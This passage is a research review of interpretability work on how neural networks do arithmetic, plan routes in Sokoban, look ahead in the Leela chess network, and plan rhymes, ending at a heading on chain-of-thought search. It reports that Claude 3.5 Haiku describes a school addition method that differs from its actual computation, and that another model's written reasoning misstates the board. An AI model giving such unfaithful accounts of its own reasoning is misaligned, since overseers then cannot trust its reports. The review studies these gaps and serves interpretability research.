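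In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the final position. Neurons in the second half of the network's layers then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on any one operation. Many respond to a recognisable numerical pattern. One neuron is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular last digit, or to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

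Rules this vague can still give an exact answer when combined. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three. A fourth rule that favours numbers between 140 and 160 leaves only 158.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the calculations that activated the neuron most and those the rule covers, so the labels are approximate. They acknowledge that they looked for patterns that people would recognise.

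The removal tests are stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on calculations covered by that rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally lowered it less on other calculations. In tests on individual calculations, removing neurons whose rules applied lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both at the end of training and in much earlier versions. The heuristics therefore did not replace some other method late in training, at least not after Pythia had become reasonably good at arithmetic.

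*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) concludes instead that three language models use a version of the clock. It finds that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines movement around circles with steady movement along a line. The circles can record remainders while the line records size. In the model it analyses in most detail, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert this into scores. The helix has nine adjustable numbers, but in some layers it describes the activations better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

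A helix for a + b is good evidence that the models represent the sum in this form. It is weaker evidence that they use the clock algorithm to compute it, because a pizza network also produces waves in a + b. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of the mechanism.

These accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that responds to one part of a circle with five positions responds to numbers with a particular remainder after division by 5. If the circle is much larger, the neuron responds to a range of numbers. According to McCracken and colleagues, even the neurons of a clock network respond to sets of numbers in this way, so someone who examined them individually might conclude that the network uses a bag of heuristics. It is still uncertain whether this reconciles the results for language models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in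 LLMs* (2026) says that researchers do not yet have a unified explanation of how these models do arithmetic.

### What Claude 3.5 Haiku does and what it reports

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced addition in one of the company's commercial language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit.

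The sum 36 + 59 must end in 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95. The estimate needs to be fairly good. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten gives 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105, so the last digit would not determine which is correct.

When asked how it had added the numbers, however, the model generated a description of the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This was not how it had calculated its answer. The mismatch can be explained without assuming deception. The model's training data contain many explanations of how people add, but producing such an explanation is a different task from producing a sum, and ordinary next-token training does not require the two to match.

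Researchers seemed to find a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but removing it hardly affected the model's sums, which fits this picture. All these results concern answers that a model gives directly. A model that writes out each column and carry before giving the total can use what it has written in later steps, and it may then be following the school method. The models studied date from 2021 to 2024, and newer ones may add differently.

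### Whether heuristics add up to an algorithm

A large set of heuristics is an algorithm in the broad sense, because it is a definite procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The school method also relies on memorised facts, the sums of single digits. Combining several incomplete clues is also a valid way to calculate, as the Chinese remainder theorem shows. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* cites the Haiku study as an example of a structured, algorithmic mechanism, in contrast to the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, although the estimate and the last digit in the Haiku study could easily count as two heuristics.

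Nikankin and colleagues reserve "algorithm" for something more robust, like the school method of addition, which can add numbers of any length using a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A collection of rules about ranges below 1,000 needs more rules to handle larger numbers. It also takes much longer to describe, which matters by Dennett's standard. In the smaller Llama model, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation, so the model has partly separate rules for adding and subtracting.

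Success on numbers of any length can't be the only test, though. The clock network with modulus 113 can't represent 114, but we would still say that it carries out an algorithm on the numbers it can represent. Its success on pairs left out of training is better evidence. That test is harder to apply to a language model, since many small sums probably appear in its training data. Longer numbers make a better test, but Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers that the models read as single tokens. They note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently, because the school method requires separate digits.

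The pattern of errors can also distinguish the procedures. A person who uses the school method but believes that 7 + 8 is 14 will go wrong whenever those digits meet in a column, and nowhere else. Someone who forgets to carry from the units will get a total ten too low, but only when the units add to ten or more. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit could also be wrong by ten, but in either direction, and even when there is nothing to carry. A model that uses a bag of heuristics should make errors where its rules give the correct answer too little support.

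Nikankin and colleagues found some evidence of this last pattern. The smaller Llama model got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. They compared 50 calculations the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable rules on average, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support, either because some neurons failed to respond when they should have or because they raised the answer's score too little. The difference was small, so it is only modest evidence about why the model fails, but we would not expect it if the model were using the school method and getting a single step wrong.

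## Search and look-ahead in game-playing networks

A network can do arithmetic using rules not found in textbooks. Games seem a harder test for such rules, because the right move can depend on an unusual reply several turns later. Conventional game programs handle this by searching ahead, and researchers have looked for something similar inside networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban.

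### Whether to expect search inside a network

Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect networks to learn search before anyone had found a clear example. Some tasks call for a very complicated policy, while training tends to favour simple ones. Search can satisfy both demands, because the weights only have to specify how to generate moves and score the results, rather than store a good move for every position. A network that searches can also work out what matters in a situation when it arises, so it needs less built-in information. Such networks are possible, since engineers have built a small tree search into a design called TreeQN.

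A forum essay, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that this argument is based on the length of a procedure and leaves out how much computation it takes to run. Programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, even though they often take longer to run. Gradient descent starts with a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of calculation in each, and adjusts the weights to make the best use of them. If a network uses some of that calculation to examine bad moves, it has less left for good heuristics.

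A chess network that runs each layer only once before producing a move can't examine every line of play, as a rough count shows. If a player has 30 legal moves in every position, looking ahead by one move, one reply and one further move leads to 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 positions. Storing these with just one number per square would take about 1.7 million numbers. The best-studied chess network has 15 layers, each of which passes on 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. That is 49,152 numbers per layer, and all 15 layers together pass on less than half of what would be needed. A conventional program avoids this problem by examining positions one after another and reusing the same memory. The network could still consider a few promising lines, or save space by recording only the squares that change.

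The fixed number of layers also weakens the claim that search is compact. A program can repeat a step a thousand times with one short loop, but each layer of an ordinary network has its own weights, so training has to produce the step again for each repetition. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so it is more likely to contain search.

The essay allows that search might be worthwhile where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. Its argument is also compatible with training producing controllers in Demski's sense, which work more like thermostats.

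Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. John Wentworth, who had defended a version of the compactness argument, objected that listing actions and evaluating each one is only brute-force search. In his sense, a search procedure takes any problem from a broad class and returns a solution, and a good one uses heuristics and subproblems to avoid most of the evaluation. The essay's author answered that this describes general problem-solving, and that a procedure is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. If a network used strong heuristics to pick three moves and then compared them, Wentworth would consider it an efficient search, while the author would barely consider it a search. It would still count as search in the strict sense, which sets no minimum number of candidates beyond "several".

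### Reading plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such games in 2019. It has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Each layer updates the values at a square mainly from the values at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before every move, and the network keeps its activations from one move to the next.

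The network is trained by reinforcement learning. It receives 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Nobody gives it the game's rules or a planning procedure. Yet it solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move, which suggests planning, although a network could conceivably use the time in some other way.

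In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of planning. They counted a network as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

Bush and colleagues first used probes to predict the player's moves at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations that one layer held for that square, and performed far better than a similar probe given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, they usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

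They then made the player stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which let the network run its layers 15 more times. Over those steps, predictions of what the player would later do became more accurate. In individual levels, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network dropped an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. Versions of the network saved during training began to benefit from extra time at about the point when probes could read their plans reliably.

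To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with directions from random probes.

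| Layer changed | Longer walk | Longer walk, random probe | Longer push | Longer push, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore forms something like a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of individual levels in which a route improved. A network might also produce arrows and follow them without comparing anything. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing how the arrows arise.

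### How the network builds and drops routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced this in the weights of another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, carry plans. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. They can read these plans directly from the activations, without a trained probe that might have supplied the structure itself.

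Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing what the other 37 channels had stored cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels' stored information cut it by 41.3%. When the researchers changed the channels for box and player movements to make the player take a different action, it took that action in 88.1% of tests.

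The network builds a route in small steps. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 7, so the player has to push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. Weights that respond to boxes and targets first raise the "right" channel at squares 1 and 6. Other weights, called plan-extension kernels, then spread this activation to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. One application adds squares 2 and 5, and a second adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. (This example is idealised; the real network has several channels for each direction.) Separate kernels handle turns. They are weaker than the ones for straight lines, so routes tend to turn only where they can't go straight on.

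The kernels encode the game's rule that pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. Walls contribute negative activations, which stop a route from growing through them. The same kernels also carry these negative values back along the route, which is how the network drops a dead end.

In one large level, a route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back from the wall and weakened the route at the junction, and the other branch grew and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the network kept the first branch and planned a route through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels. It prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in channels for the next few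 moves, where negative values also have other uses.

If two routes leave the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and the weaker one soon becomes inactive. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes, one going right and then down, the other down and then right. Normally one of the routes disappeared within about two steps. When they removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This competition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels.

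### Candidates, evaluation and objective

The Sokoban network has the parts that the strict definition of search requires. Its candidates are partial routes, several of which can be active at once. The strength of a route's activation serves as its evaluation, with targets strengthening it and walls weakening it. Competition between directions determines the choice, and interfering with the strengths or the competition changes the outcome as expected. The network grows all the routes together and evaluates them as they grow, unlike a textbook program that generates complete plans and scores them one at a time. The statement "this network searches for routes" is still true of its procedure as well as its results.

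Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, with an internal process that makes plans to serve a learned value function. This claim depends on whether the network represents an objective, and one of their own experiments shows that such an objective would be odd. They started the network with two unfinished routes already in its activations. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

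So the network doesn't compare routes by length, even though training penalised every step. In ordinary play it usually takes short routes because they are complete sooner, and a complete route suppresses its rivals. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise from the one it uses to choose. Someone who watched this network play would conclude that it prefers short routes. Internally, it selects whichever route connects first and most strongly, and the difference shows only when someone tampers with the activations or finds a level where the two criteria lead to different routes.

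Whether this counts as an explicitly represented objective is a matter of degree. The network has channels that mark the targets, and its activations rank the routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues describe no component that scores a finished plan, as a chess program's evaluation function does, and the preference for short routes is spread through the weights that extend them. A good test would be to try to make the network push boxes to another kind of square by changing one part of it and leaving the route-building weights alone. If that worked, the case that the network contains an objective and a search that serves it would be much stronger.

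The account predicts behaviour on unfamiliar levels. The network trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and it often fails on much larger ones because activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 for the original network. Larger multipliers can leave the plan stuck in a loop. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan it follows.

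This shows that inner search can occur, but it doesn't refute *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Sokoban levels resemble the mazes that the essay makes an exception for, and the recurrent design lets the network repeat a computation using the same weights. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, which suggests that the game matters as well as the design.

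### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who will win, and the search program uses both to explore thousands of continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. In a single pass, the network turns a position into a probability for every legal move. Playing this way, it has a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

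The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that processes the board's 64 squares as a language model processes tokens. It was trained to imitate the results of a search. The forum essay describes this type of network as the most confusing case, because it probably does not search but might go wrong in ways similar to a system that does.

In this research, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one of the puzzles, White starts by moving a knight to a square where a pawn can take it, which looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't foresee the third move. Black takes the knight, and White gives checkmate with a rook.

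Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead seemed most likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations, one square at a time, with those from the altered board.

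The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Patching it in a middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million that the network computes for each position, reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, so that a "knight head" connects squares a knight's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped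 the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. Blocking the matching heads in this way reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses the matching heads to work out what the piece could do after it arrives.

A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same probe was 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the information came from the trained network.

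These results are evidence of look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which search would require, and they make no claim about ordinary positions. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how the network handles several lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square where the third move of one line would land often made the first move of the other line more likely. A network that weighs one continuation against another should behave this way.

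Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could read the seventh only somewhat better than in a random network. How the network handles future moves depends heavily on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially if checkmate follows, while another head matters more in long lines without checkmate. In the patching experiments, the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they landed on squares that the other moves didn't use, although probes could read them. This is surprising if the network searches, because a search has to allow for replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious.

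Neither study found where the network evaluates each line, and Cruz accepts that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Suppose the network had learned many patterns, each covering a few squares and adding to the score of one first move. Disrupting a square in one pattern would then favour the move supported by another, as happened in the two-line puzzles. The experiment that blocked the rook heads is harder to explain this way, since it shows that the network uses the legal moves of a piece from a square the piece hasn't reached. There is therefore good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some hard positions, but it is less certain that Leela searches than that the Sokoban network does.

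### Correct moves that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at puzzles that Leela got wrong. They adapted the logit lens to the same network to see which move it ranked highest after each layer.

The moves make some sense at every layer. In one puzzle, the early layers favour greedy captures and the middle ones favour checks. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose quickly to about 1,000 by the sixth layer and then barely changed for several more. It reached 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

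In many puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first after some middle layer but no longer did so by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. They required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct earlier moves, so it could follow the winning line once the first move was made. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

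A middle layer could favour the right move without look-ahead, because about three quarters of the correct moves in these puzzles are checks, a similar share are captures, and the earlier layers already favour both kinds of move. To test whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles.

The results were much the same. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Removing the single attention value between the third and first moves' squares reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also tested the forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the second-last layer. In 29.9% of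 these, removing that one attention value moved the correct move out of first place. So look-ahead was active, and in a good number of cases the correct move's ranking depended on it. In the others, different heads or a general bias towards attacking moves may have kept the correct move in first place.

The network overrides the correct move late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feedforward step could have displaced it. The correct line usually involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. To measure this tendency, the researchers used formulas from an older chess engine that score features such as the king's safety and the threats against it. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that improved the player's own safety.

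They then tested whether this preference causes the override. Using ordinary positions and no puzzles, they calculated a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. When they pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushing in random directions helped far less.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but the 71.7% figure does not measure how often it is the only cause. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no correct answer to restore. Puzzles favour attacking play, so a change that makes the network play more aggressively will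 solve some of them whatever the reason for the original failure.

### Why the training objective is not to blame

Leela's network learns to match the share of visits that the search program gave each move, so training may have favoured the safe moves in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle. On average it spent 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and in 99.4% of puzzles it visited the correct move most. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but they probably didn't occur in its training data. Safe moves are usually good in the games that the network did learn from, and its preference for them carries over to positions where it does harm.

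*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which trains a newer Leela network to play better without a search program, instead cites the override as an example of the mismatch between imitating a search and playing without one. This mismatch may well matter in general, since a search program can recover from a poor suggestion and a network on its own can't. But in these puzzles, the search that the network was supposed to imitate nearly always favoured the correct move.

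The network also predicts who will win from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it predicted a better result after the correct move than after the move it chose. It can't use this comparison to choose its move, because the comparison takes a separate pass for each position and the network gets only one pass. A search program outside the network can make the comparison, and with enough search the full engine does find the solution. It would need less search if it used move suggestions from the second-last layer. In puzzles that the network already solves, however, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

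### What "searches for the best move" claims about the output

In a conventional chess program, the search determines the move, so a program that finds a forced checkmate plays it. In Leela's network, look-ahead is one of several influences on each move's score. Suppose look-ahead puts a sacrifice 2 points ahead of a quiet move, but a later layer subtracts 3 points because the sacrifice exposes the king. The network then plays the quiet move, even though the look-ahead worked correctly.

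"The network searches for the best move" suggests both that the network contains a search and that the search decides what it plays. Even if future work finds every part of a search inside Leela, the second claim is false for the forgotten puzzles, where it predicts the winning move but Leela plays another. It is more accurate to say that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and that the result influences its move without fully determining it. The original phrase fits the Sokoban network better, because the channels that hold its routes largely control its next action.

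The choice of positions hid this difference at first. Jenner and colleagues had good reason to keep only puzzles that Leela solved, since they needed to know which future moves to look for. But the look-ahead and the output always agree in solved puzzles, so these can't show what happens when the two conflict. The forgotten puzzles also undermine the common inference that a network that misses a checkmate in two can't look that far ahead, because in many of these cases it had.

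A good move can also suggest planning that did not take place, particularly if it comes with an explanation. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model that learned a small board game by reinforcement and writes out its reasoning before each move. On one noughts and crosses board, the model writes that its move will make the opponent block and will then force a win. The move is optimal, but the written reasoning gets the contents of the board wrong. The paper concludes that the model relies on features of the prompt and does not search from the actual position. The move is not evidence of planning either, because under the usual rules the opponent has two ways to win on that board and the model can block only one. Both of its legal moves therefore lose, and either would count as optimal.

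## Planning ahead in language models

A language model produces one token at a time, but in a rhyming couplet the end of the second line has to match the end of the first. Couplets are useful for studying planning because researchers know roughly where the rhyme will come and can look for signs that the model prepared for it. "The model planned its rhyme" can mean at least three things:

- The activations contain information about the rhyme word before the model writes the line.
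- That information affects the words in between, so that the line leads up to the rhyme.
- The model compares several possible rhyme words and chooses one by the result.

A model searches in the strict sense only if it compares candidates. A model that immediately settles on "night" and writes towards it has planned without searching. Finding information about later outputs in a model's internal state doesn't show that the model planned them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs, although the task needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes the later word (forward planning) and also causes earlier words that make the later word fit (backward planning).

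### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that it chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

The researchers examined the model through features, which are the units of a second model trained to imitate its feedforward layers. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made "habit" a much more likely ending and changed the words before it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Inserting features for "green" from another poem could make the line end in "green", even though it didn't rhyme. This worked only at the line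 break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

The "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which explains the form of the original line. This is good evidence that the planned word caused some of the words in between. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their features may not capture every plan, or Haiku may not always plan.

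Whether Haiku compared the two words is less clear. Both were active, and suppressing one made the other more likely, as we would expect if the model were choosing between them. However, a language model always scores many possible tokens, and picking the highest score is not a search unless the scores reflect where each choice leads. In the Sokoban network, walls weakened the representations of routes that ran into them. The equivalent in Haiku would be "habit" losing activation because no sensible line leads to it, and Lindsey and colleagues report no such effect.

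### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar mechanisms in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after it should be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, and among the models in between, the larger ones did better.

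In the successful cases, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Removing them made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected models that had wrongly written "a". Holding all the other features fixed made the effect much weaker. So most of the influence passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an", rather than directly from the "accountant" features to the score for "an".

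Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it mostly used the rhyme only near the end of the second line, when features that detect an approaching line ending made it attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but with the new rhyme still inserted, the model was equally likely to complete it after the original line as after the altered one.

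These models therefore plan forward when they write couplets but show little sign of planning backward. The exceptions are mostly local, as in a few couplets where a feature for "night" became active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn backward planning late because it is demanding and each task needs its own mechanism. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on them to learn it, because it supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict "accountant", even if the model would have written "a".

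### Plans that a probe can read and plans that the model uses

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes on the first word of the new line. In the Gemma family, they did so at every size.

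They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright", but replaced its activations at the line break with those from a line ending in "fear". In Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, the second line then rhymed with the replacement word in 63% of samples at the best layer. In every other model, patching the line break had little or no effect. Patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in most of them, so these models apparently kept using that word directly to choose the rhyme.

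In those models, the line break may attend to "fright" and copy its sound without the copy affecting any later position, which would explain why the probes still succeeded. In the large Gemma model, five attention heads do most of the copying that affects the rhyme. Patching only the information they carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui measured the final rhyme, so their patching shows forward planning in one model but does not test whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme.

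In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and called implicit planning universal, a much broader conclusion. They computed the average difference between activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the activations at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the later rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

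The two sets of results largely agree, and the dispute is about what counts as a plan. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line, typically in early layers, may amount to replacing that word with another. This would have the same effect on a model that used the word to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test, in which they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the remaining text. If the line was leading up to the rhyme, a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" should produce "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than chance, and every model did. This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's finding of weak backward planning, but their test kept the new rhyme inserted while the model finished the line, which could hide a small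 benefit from the wording.

Models may also prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words of a line. This would fit both sets of results, and it is a more modest ability than composing a whole line around its ending. In the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information, and they usually affect word choice towards the end of the line.

### Early commitment in two small models

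*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) studies Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. It uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a network commits to an answer in an early layer and no later layer corrects it. In one verse, Gemma had to complete the line "And found a hidden passage" with a rhyme for "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that sound and inserted one for "around". Doing this at the last position in the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46%, while doing it at any other position had almost no effect.

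The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the result for Haiku. In a correction of July 2026, Jacopin explains that the intervention works at the end of the prompt but has no effect at the line break. The rhyme is the next word after the prompt, so the experiment can't show that the model planned for it in advance. "Early" here refers to the model's layers, not to the position of words in the text.

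The evidence that the commitment is irrevocable also has other possible explanations. In a test of factual recall, replacing the activations at the subject of a sentence changed Llama's answer 22.5% of the time in the first four layers and never in the last four. By then, the network may have copied the relevant information to the end of the prompt. The claim can't hold for all networks, since later layers of the chess network Leela often overrode a correct move.

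Jacopin also suggests that a network can search with up to 16 layers but needs more to commit. This is only a hypothesis based on two models, which also differ in their training data. "Search" here means that rhyme words appear in the intermediate layers. These words persist to the output in Gemma and fade in Llama, but a word can appear and fade without the network comparing it with anything.

### Search written out in text

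None of these studies establishes that a language model compares possible rhymes internally. Search is easier to find in the text a model generates. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They often propose an approach, check it and abandon it. Because the model reads its own earlier text, this search doesn't have to fit into a single pass through the network.

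*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how much working step by step helps. The expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x equals 1 wherever it is defined. Strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, never gave the right value at x = π when asked for it directly. When told to work step by step, a model could cancel the common factors and reach 1.

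Harder problems need more than a list of steps. Xiang and colleagues discuss a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution takes a few sentences, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. The published solution leaves out the approaches that failed, so training on such solutions gives a model the result of a search but few examples of searching.

One remedy is to train the model on written records of searches. A program explores a problem by trying steps and going back when they fail, and engineers write out its attempts as a single text. For the Countdown puzzle of making 44 from 28, 3, 4 and 52, the text might start with 52 − 28 = 24, note that 24, 3 and 4 can't make 44, then go back and try 28 − 4 = 24, 24/3 = 8 and 52 − 8 = 44. Next-token training on many such texts teaches the model to produce the dead ends and the returns as well as the solution.

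Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that leads to right answers. Suppose half of a model's attempts include a check, and that attempts with a check are right 60% of the time and the others 40%. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the baseline is the average reward of 0.5, attempts with a check score 0.1 above the baseline on average and the others 0.1 below. Policy-gradient updates will therefore tend to make checking more common, although nobody wrote a rule requiring it. They also strengthen useless sentences that happen to appear in successful attempts.

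Xiang and colleagues recommend training models on written-out searches, then using reinforcement learning. They argue that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models, behave as if they search in their text. But a model could write text that reads like a search and still reach its answer in some other way.

### Whether the written steps determine the answer

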